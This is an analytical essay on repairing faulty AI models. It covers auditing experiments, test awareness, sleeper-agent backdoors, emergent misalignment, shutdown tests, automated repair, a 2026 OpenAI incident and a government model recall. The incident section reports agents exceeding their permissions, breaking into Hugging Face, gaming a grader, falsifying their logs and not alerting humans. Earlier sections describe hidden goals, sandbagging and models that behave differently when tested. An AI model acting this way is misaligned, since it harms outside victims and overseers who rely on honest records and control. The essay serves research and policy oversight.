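Experiments can directly test whether engineers can repair a trained AI model, which history cannot show. If a model starts giving dangerous advice, its developer can withdraw it or try to correct it. Withdrawing it protects people but also deprives them of its benefits. To correct it, the developer has to find the fault, understand it well enough to stop it from returning, and remove it without damaging the rest of the model. Researchers have tested each of these steps, often by planting a fault and checking whether other people or AI systems can find it or remove it through further training.

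### Searching for a planted fault

In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a goal and conceal it, then had four teams who did not know the goal look for it. The goal was reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a model's work is scored instead of doing what people want. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it. The paper also cites a 2025 exercise by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access, which lets investigators send prompts and read the answers but not look inside the model, was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. An outside investigator may therefore need more access than a customer has.

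Such exercises are hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer cannot search for it again. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI agent and built 56 faulty models for it to examine. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was trained not to disclose it. The agent could chat with the model in every run, and in some runs it also had another tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any guess was right.

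With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58%. It had the model continue raw text without the usual chat format, using varied openings supplied by a second AI model. Tools that examined a model's internals did less well on average, though they sometimes helped a great deal. For example, in one model that was biased against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 14 of 16 with a tool that describes internal activity in words. With two of the tools that don't examine internals, it found the bias in 15 of 16.

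The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the fault into the model. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models but only 22.2% on the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Some tools worsened the agent's performance by leading it to investigate faults that did not exist.

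These rates could underestimate or overestimate success in real investigations. The agent ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger investigator might do better. But it was told that each model had a planted fault, and it had ten guesses. An investigator looking into a real incident may not know whether there is one fault, several or none. The results also suggest that, besides a legal right of access to a model's internals, investigators would need control over the format of the conversation, which an ordinary chat service does not allow, and time to work out which tools suit the model.

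### Models that recognise a test

A search for faults can mislead if a model behaves differently in tests and in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell the two apart. The researchers assembled 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked the models which were which. The score is, in effect, the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest did best.

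Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted. Their records of real use came from public sources and may not resemble a company's own traffic. However, a model can detect a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for each of six models, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using only the model's internal activity.

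The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test. But Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers changed a model's safety-related behaviour by strengthening or weakening its internal signal for "this is a test". At least one outside evaluator has declined to assess a model's alignment, meaning whether its aims fit its developer's, because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

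Training may make models more likely to recognise that they are being tested. Li and colleagues note that the rate at which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was in a test rose from 20% to 80% during its training. If bad behaviour in tests falls over the same period, the model may have improved, or it may have become better at spotting tests. A developer that trains a model against deception and then reports a lower rate of deception has to rule out the second explanation.

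Regulation after the fact has an advantage here because the records of an incident come from real use. The advantage does not last, because someone has to check the repair once a developer says it has fixed the model, and the quickest way to check is another test.

### Explaining what a model did

After finding that a model misbehaves, investigators also have to establish why. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a lightweight commercial model. They built an approximate copy of it from 30 million "features", components that often stand for a recognisable concept. They could then diagram, for a single prompt, which features influenced which others on the way to the answer.

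A diagram of an approximate copy is only a hypothesis about the original, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in the original model. In the example of Dallas and its state capital, they suppressed the pattern for Texas and activated the one for California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This shows that the pattern helped to produce the answer, which makes it much better evidence than a plausible story.

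The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They write that even in those cases, the diagrams captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. An investigator can't choose which cases to present, as researchers can, and has to explain the particular answer that caused harm. If incidents were no easier to trace than the prompts the researchers tried, the method would leave about three in four unexplained.

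*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for explaining a model's activations in ordinary language. Activations are the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. The researchers train one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have carried much of the information. In their experiments, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the numbers.

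The method helped Anthropic diagnose a real fault before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, well before it wrote any Russian. The researchers therefore suspected the training data, where they found questions translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. They had traced the fault to a cause that engineers could correct, much as investigators would after an ordinary accident.

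Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the method to an AI agent investigating the model from Anthropic's 2025 auditing exercise. The agent could find the root cause of the model's misbehaviour without seeing its training data, which earlier agents had needed. This would help outside investigators, because developers guard their training data closely. Investigators would still need the model's weights, or the developer's help, to read its activations.

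The descriptions also contain many false statements. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, the method named a chronicle that the text did not mention. General themes were more reliable than details, and a claim that recurred across neighbouring words was more likely to be true. Researchers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they have no independent record of a model's "thoughts" for checking the other claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions to suggest hypotheses, which they then test by other means. A court or regulator would be unwise to treat a description alone as proof of what a model was "thinking".

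In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write of neural networks that "we do not understand how they work or reliably control what they do". The Future of Life Institute made a very similar claim in 2023, and the two are not fully independent, since Yoshua Bengio advised on both. But the survey supports the claim with a detailed review of the research. They also warn that a partial or mistaken explanation can create false confidence.

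As with the boiler test of 1852, a partial explanation can be enough. Correcting mistranslated training data did not require anyone to understand every calculation in Claude Opus 4.6. The explanation has to identify something that engineers can change, and changing it has to remove the fault.

### Planted triggers that survive retraining

In the best-known experiment on removing faults, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave only when a prompt contained a particular trigger. They then applied the standard safety training of the time, including adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) recounts that the planted behaviour survived every method and that adversarial training made it harder to detect.

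*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* infers that if safety training cannot remove a deception that researchers know about, it is even less likely to remove one that arises unnoticed. This is plausible but not certain, because Hubinger and colleagues planted the deception deliberately, and one that arises by accident may be less firmly established.

Later results are more hopeful. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) found that retraining a model to ignore one known trigger also removed the effect of others. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) uses a similar effect to weaken triggers that nobody has identified. The developer plants its own trigger and then trains the model to ignore it. If an unknown trigger relies on some of the same internal mechanisms as the planted one, the training weakens the unknown trigger too.

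The repair may still be incomplete. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that an agent can stop acting on a trigger but still recognise it. Repairs are also harder to verify outside experiments. Experimenters can confirm that a hidden trigger no longer works because they know what it is. A developer that treats its model for unknown triggers cannot run this check, so it cannot tell whether the treatment succeeded or there was nothing to remove.

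### Reversing broad misalignment

Flawed training data in one area can cause faults in unrelated areas. In 2025, Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with security holes, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Researchers call this "emergent misalignment". It matters for regulation because a developer could accidentally cause it with a batch of bad training data.

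*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the fault with 6,000 examples, then reversed it by training the model on about 120 examples of secure code. The model then gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time, which amounted to a single ambiguous case. A similar amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour were still above their original level after considerably more training.

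They also found part of the explanation by comparing the model's internal features before and after the bad training. One feature was most active on text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it in the faulty models suppressed the misbehaviour. The feature could also serve as an early warning, because it became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the standard test still showed no misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, obtained similar results in four open-weight models. Adjusting single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in healthy models and brought faulty ones almost back to normal.

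Researchers could therefore find this fault, partly explain it and largely remove it. But Wang and colleagues point out that this was an easy case, because they already knew what the bad behaviour was, a simple test detected it, and they could compare the model with a version from shortly before the fault appeared. They do not claim that light retraining would fix other kinds of misalignment.

Even the easy case has proved less simple than it looked. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes experiments in which a few good examples seemed to cure a model almost at once, but this effect depended largely on the length of the responses in the training data. After the researchers corrected for length, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

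A more serious objection is that retraining may hide the fault from the usual tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip, so it would have passed as safe on a standard test that didn't mention fish.

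The same happened with insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on data that was 20% insecure code and otherwise ordinary helpful conversations. The model then gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on standard questions, but 22.3% of the time when instructed to format its answer like code. Training on good examples afterwards worked better than mixing in ordinary conversations. After 10,000 good examples, the rate with the code-like format fell to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without it.

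A rate of 0.41% is a large improvement, but bad answers this rare are hard to detect. If every answer had the same independent chance of being bad, even a tester who knew the right format and asked 100 questions in it would see no bad answer about two times in three. The tester would need about 730 such questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Another proposed remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable, so that the model does not learn it as its normal conduct. Dubiński and colleagues found that this suppresses misalignment in ordinary use, but that the original instruction, or harmless instructions that resemble it, can bring it back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that revived the behaviour most strongly also produced internal activity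 most similar to that of the original instruction. A developer that knows the original instruction could use this similarity to decide which prompts to test.

### Shutdown tests

If a repair fails, the developer must be able to stop the system. The off-switch game showed only the conditions under which a machine would have a reason to allow this, so researchers have tested what real models do. Schlatter and colleagues gave models a series of questions and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions.

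*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading systems may already resist shutdown in some situations. But it argues that, for twelve of the models, most of the results could just as well count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also distinguishes the finding that a model sometimes resists in an experiment from the much stronger claim that future models would resist when resisting would lead to catastrophe.

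The task was artificial, and little was at stake. A model that answers one question too many may have put finishing its task ahead of an instruction to stop, but this is little evidence of how it would behave while running a company's computer network. Reassuring results have the same limitation, since a model that stops when told to in a simple exercise may not stop during real work. For a hosted model, it matters more whether the developer can cut off its computers without the model's cooperation.

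### Automated repair of known failures

The strongest evidence that developers can repair models comes from work in which AI agents did the repairs. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten known failures, including deception, invented facts, social bias and sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong). The agents repaired small open-weight models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights.

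For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It could also build on the other agents' results. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced performance in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following.

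The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved on each test:

(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that rose from 60% to 72% on a test would have closed 30% of the gap to 100%. For each failure, the researchers took the geometric mean of three to five such figures. This mean is zero if any figure is zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving on one test and neglecting the rest.

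For all ten failures, the agents' top method also beat the untreated model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and mostly held in longer conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the failure. But when agents worked against only one test, the repair did not generalise. A regulator that ordered a developer to pass a single named test might therefore get a model that passes the test but still has the fault.

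Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents had an advantage, because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, whereas the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. The result still suggests that a developer could search for a repair quickly and cheaply, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and the researchers earned $150.

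The agents reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. In individual runs on sycophancy, for example, the full system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap. The agents also needed supervision. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result.

In a further experiment, closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours repairing an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, using around 2,400 training examples. The repaired model scored 65% in an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full safety training. This result is impressive for so little data, but it is weaker evidence than the tests on the small models because Sonnet 5 had been optimising its results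 on the same kind of audit.

All of this depends on being able to measure the failure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have no test to work with when a failure is new, or was too minor in earlier models for anyone to build one. Other failures may appear only when an agent works on a task for days, which would make each attempt at a repair slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues worry that safety may then improve more slowly than capability.

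Developers can therefore probably reduce a fault quickly if they can describe it, provoke it reliably and measure it in several ways. They are much less likely to succeed with faults that depend on a rare trigger, or that disappear when a model recognises a test, because they can't be sure that a repair worked. The faults that cause harm after release are likely to include many of these, since a careful developer will already have tested for the ones it knows about. Investigators can use the records of an incident to build a test for a previously unknown fault, but this helps only if the records are usable and the harm is small enough that a later repair still matters.

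## The July 2026 OpenAI incident and what investigators could reconstruct

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test communicated without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators had to explain the failure from the records it left behind, with no known answer to check their explanation against. On 26 August, OpenAI and a team of outside researchers each published an account of what happened.

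### The test and the attack

In the ExploitGym test, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden code, or "flag", as proof. OpenAI approved a restart of its tests on 7 July and launched tens of thousands of agents. It intended each agent to work alone, without open access to the internet. It ran the tests without some of the safeguards that its public products have, to measure the models' full abilities. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

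The agents' persistence became a problem because some tasks may have no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another were among those 198. On 8 July a stuck agent discovered that it could leave notes for others in an internal store of software packages. Within hours more than 50 agents were using the store as a message board, and by 13 July about 1,200 had done so, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents also divided up the work. Nine of the 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random had received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent.

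The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that an automated grader would check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks. Instead they spent days looking for ways to fool the grader and broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the grader worked.

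On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face logins exposed on the internet. The next day agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, less than three days after the first message on the board. About 700 agents took part. Early on 12 July many of them, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same time, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

### Warning signs and discovery

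OpenAI could have intervened much earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. OpenAI says in its technical report that on-call staff linked the alert to an ExploitGym run that was using an improvised message board, and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the software store and put it out of service. Security staff then found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the store, which erased the messages, and the tests resumed.

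OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. Between them, employees had seen most of the evidence, but apparently nobody with the authority to stop the tests had put it together. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

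The way OpenAI classified such behaviour may have contributed, since a security incident calls for action the same day, while a research finding can be published months later. In a separate episode, agents began posting on a wiki on 24 May and exchanged methods of escaping their test environments, until a moderator noticed the traffic in June. OpenAI told SiliconANGLE that it had filed this episode under research rather than security because it had historically treated misalignment largely as a research question.

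Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before anyone at OpenAI had connected it with the test. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. By then agents had turned to OpenAI's research computers, where they eventually gained administrator control of a cluster. On 19 July an alert about that activity led OpenAI to investigate. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face logins among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those logins after the attack. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, about eight weeks after its employees first saw agents behaving this way.

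### Three investigators and six days

Three people conducted the outside inquiry: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates frontier AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control. They made three two-day visits to OpenAI. They did not accept payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned, and whether they hid their actions. The investigation formally covered 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the evidence dated from 7 July or later. Several important subjects were out of scope: how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

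The investigators could not query the main model, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers. Locking the model away was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from recreating the situation to test whether the agents would behave the same way again. They had to infer everything from logs and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers.

On the first visit, the investigators began with about 80 transcripts of agents' written reasoning and actions, and later received about 200 more. On the second visit, they estimated that these transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity; OpenAI's own estimate was roughly 30%. Before the third visit, they asked for transcripts selected by a simple search for every agent that had used the board, and OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200.

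To check whether this larger collection was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI agent search for the author of each. It found the exact action that produced 93 of them and a likely author for another six. With one author missing out of 100, up to about 5% of the board's messages could plausibly have come from agents outside the collection. Gaps within the transcripts reduced coverage further, to a little over 90% of activity on the board. The check could not measure messages agents exchanged elsewhere, though the investigators believed these were few.

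On their third visit, Wijk and colleagues learned that a recurring term they had thought referred to a phase of one of the agents' projects was the name of the agent that had coordinated hundreds of others. They also learned that agents had falsified some of their records. The public account would have lacked both findings if the inquiry had ended after two days, as planned.

Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so three people could not read them in the time available. The investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits. *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes this dependence as a possible weakness of the inquiry. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but they made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time,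 and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying in its analysis, but were not confident they would have detected a lie. Using another company's model would have reduced this concern, but OpenAI would have had to share confidential records with a competitor. The investigators thought a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but concluded that they could not have done the work in six days without AI.

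### Falsified records

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, contained entries that an agent had falsified. An agent could make its record show one command while a different one ran, or show a result that the command had not produced. In one test, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST" instead. About 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their records.

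The falsifications the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. Judging by the agents' written reasoning, they were meant for the automated grader, not for human investigators. None seems to have altered the account of the attack. However, the 7% figure is a minimum, because more skilful falsifications would be harder to find. An earlier AI search of the transcripts for deception had missed the practice entirely.

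The usual advice is to keep copies of logs where an agent can't reach them, and such copies helped here. Many agents tried to delete or rewrite earlier entries, but the logs they could reach were not the ones investigators used, and the investigators found no case in which an agent succeeded. But if an entry was false when the system recorded it, the protected copy is false too. To correct it, investigators need a second record from a source the agent does not control, such as the logs of the company it broke into. The visible steps an agent had to take to set up the falsification also helped investigators somewhat.

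The evidence about the agents' motives is weaker than the evidence about their actions. An AI classifier labeled 97 of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour as interested in the grader, but the investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully. The labels also rely on the agents' written reasoning, which does not always reflect their motives. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI designed its training to make models less likely to learn to disguise their goals in this reasoning, and the investigators found no sign that agents had falsified it to fool the grader.

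### How independent was the inquiry?

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit OpenAI with inviting respected researchers but object that the company chose both the investigators and what they saw. OpenAI will also decide what to do about the findings. It could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so, but readers cannot check this.

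METR also depends on good relations with the companies it examines. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but readers cannot tell how much this concern changed the report.

The investigators describe their access more favourably. OpenAI invited them back twice when their drafts described gaps in the evidence, gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and let its staff speak to them during a busy period. They called the exercise an excellent precedent. The published report also describes hundreds of agents joining an attack and almost none even considering whether to warn a human. OpenAI evidently did not use its right of redaction to remove these unflattering findings.

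Those two accounts are compatible. The investigators were free enough to publish serious criticism of the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry and excluded some of the questions a regulator would most need answered. An official body with legal powers could have demanded the remaining data and set its own scope. Cotra later argued that the public should not have to rely on companies to bring in investigators voluntarily.

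OpenAI's technical report covers much of what the outside inquiry left out, including the earlier warnings and the attack on its research computers. The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings. But the METR and Redwood team did not see the report before publication and did not check its claims, so the public account of OpenAI's missed warnings comes mainly from OpenAI.

### Pauses and a faster halt

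OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work using the family of research models behind the attack and locked away their weights, though it found and shut down one more version on 29 July. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards successful outputs) for its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Under new rules, an automated monitor should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the work.

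OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the company had run no such monitor on these tests and the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI has since used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour. The monitor's success on the July records is therefore weak evidence that it would catch a new kind of misconduct.

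On 20 September, another research model got around its internet restrictions to consult an outside chatbot. Detection took minutes, when it had previously taken weeks. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

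OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, and during the pause it also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model had become more persistent but "didn't quite meet the bar". In the same week, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company had reviewed an accident and concluded that it needed more checks beforehand.

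In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. With that system, a run like the one in September could end about 19 minutes after it first went wrong, if someone gave the order as soon as they acknowledged the alert. Nearly all of that time would be spent noticing the problem. The system would have made little difference on 27 June, when staff saw the message board and decided to let the run continue.

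### The five conditions

The incident met three of the five conditions for acting afterwards, though one of them slowly, and met two only in part.

| Condition | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the harm | Partly met | Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems; OpenAI's staff saw earlier signs but did not stop the tests |
| Someone can trace it | Met | The two companies matched stolen logins one day after OpenAI's alert of 19 July |
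| Investigators understand it | Partly met | They reconstructed the main events, but could not rerun the main model |
| Someone can stop the system | Met, slowly | OpenAI needed four days to shut down the models it knew about, and ten to find the last version |
| The harm is small enough | Met | Agents copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of other data |

The attack was easy to trace partly because the agents made little effort to hide from people. In its own investigation, Hugging Face found the name of an OpenAI server and the outside account where the agents had stored stolen logins. If the agents had concealed where they came from, Hugging Face might not have been able to identify the attacker. Tracing an attack to a company also does not settle whether the company is legally responsible. California has sued OpenAI, and that question is now in dispute.

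On the third condition, OpenAI identified several causes: agents cheated to earn higher scores, persisted with impossible tasks, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. It found that some kinds of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and training had then reinforced them. OpenAI also built a new test from the incident. When it gave a model the instructions and software setup used in public ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack the surrounding computers during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold.

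The experiments on known faults would lead us to expect this kind of repair, since OpenAI could now describe and measure the fault. But on 20 September, less than a month after the two reports, another model escaped through a different weakness. Understanding the first incident had not been enough to prevent a related one. The second incident was much smaller, so the new safeguards may have helped, but two cases are too few to establish that.

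### "It was contained" and "it was a near miss"

People who regard the incident as contained can point out that Hugging Face recovered, OpenAI's customers lost no data, and OpenAI could shut the model down because it ran on the company's own computers. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved fairly cautiously. Some agents refused to join the attack. Another proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset for access, but dropped the idea when a second agent objected that this would manipulate a real person.

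Those who call the incident a near miss point to how the attack ended. The mass stoppage of 12 July removed the main coordinators before Hugging Face locked anyone out. Wijk and colleagues could not explain the stoppage, but thought that an outside process had probably ended the runs unexpectedly. If so, the attack lost most of its force through an event that nobody is known to have intended as a defence. More than 90% of the agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined in, although many wrote that it was outside their task. The investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

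Both sides accept that the damage was small but disagree about why. One explanation is that the agents were only trying to get a better test score and kept to some limits, in which case similar agents may rarely do much worse. But if the damage was small because the runs happened to stop, the next group might go further. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to know what the agents would have done with more time or a different goal, which was outside the investigators' scope.

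METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) offers some support to each side. It concluded that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but could not make them highly robust against shutdown attempts.

The incident shows that agents can organise an attack nobody ordered, that a leading developer can overlook the signs for weeks, and that three outsiders with enough data can reconstruct most of what happened. One case is not enough to estimate how often such incidents occur or how large the next will be. The case is also unusual because the victim was a technology company that detected the intrusion and announced it within days. When an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site in June, the authorities did not hear of it until September, according to TechSpot.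 Incidents that nobody has noticed are missing from the record, so the known cases probably make harm by AI agents look easier to detect than it is.

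## Government recalls and lawsuits against AI developers

OpenAI itself decided when to shut down the models behind the July attack. A month earlier, the US government had ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two models that the company wanted to keep selling, which it did within hours. State governments have since pursued a slower remedy by asking courts to decide what OpenAI should have done before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

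### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in areas such as hacking, while Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and went to a more limited group of users. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a US government directive arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern on 12 June. It required the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, and Anthropic suspended access to them for all its customers.

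In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the software developer Willison (2026) noted that he could still use Fable 5 at 9:01 pm. He then ran a script that messaged the model about once a minute. The script received its last reply just before 9:58 pm and an error at 9:59 pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived. Other users may have lost access at different times, but his log is consistent with Anthropic's account of a shutdown that evening.

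The Commerce Department issued the directive under its power to control exports. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. Export controls mainly restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad, but American law also counts giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". The ban therefore depended on users' nationality rather than their location, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

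The ban on foreigners became a worldwide shutdown because nationality is hard to check online. An online service can estimate which country a user is in, but it cannot easily tell a French engineer in Chicago from an American one. Many people also reach a model through software their employer has connected to it, so the developer may not know who they are. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive* reports that Anthropic could not reliably apply a nationality rule in real time.

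The government first relaxed the ban by letting more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic announced on 30 June that the controls had been lifted, and restored access worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release, and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. It also promised to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, and on a shared plan for responding to them. These commitments concern procedures and later models, so the return of Fable 5 does not show that anyone had repaired a fault in it.

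### Was the order justified?

The administration feared that hostile users could jailbreak the models. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no specifics, and that officials described only a narrow technique, in which a user asks the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the technique revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities. The company found that other public models could identify them without a jailbreak.

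Anthropic distinguishes this narrow jailbreak from a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities. Before the launch, the company, outside organisations and the American and British governments spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet prevent every narrow jailbreak. It argues that if one justified a recall, developers could hardly release any new models.

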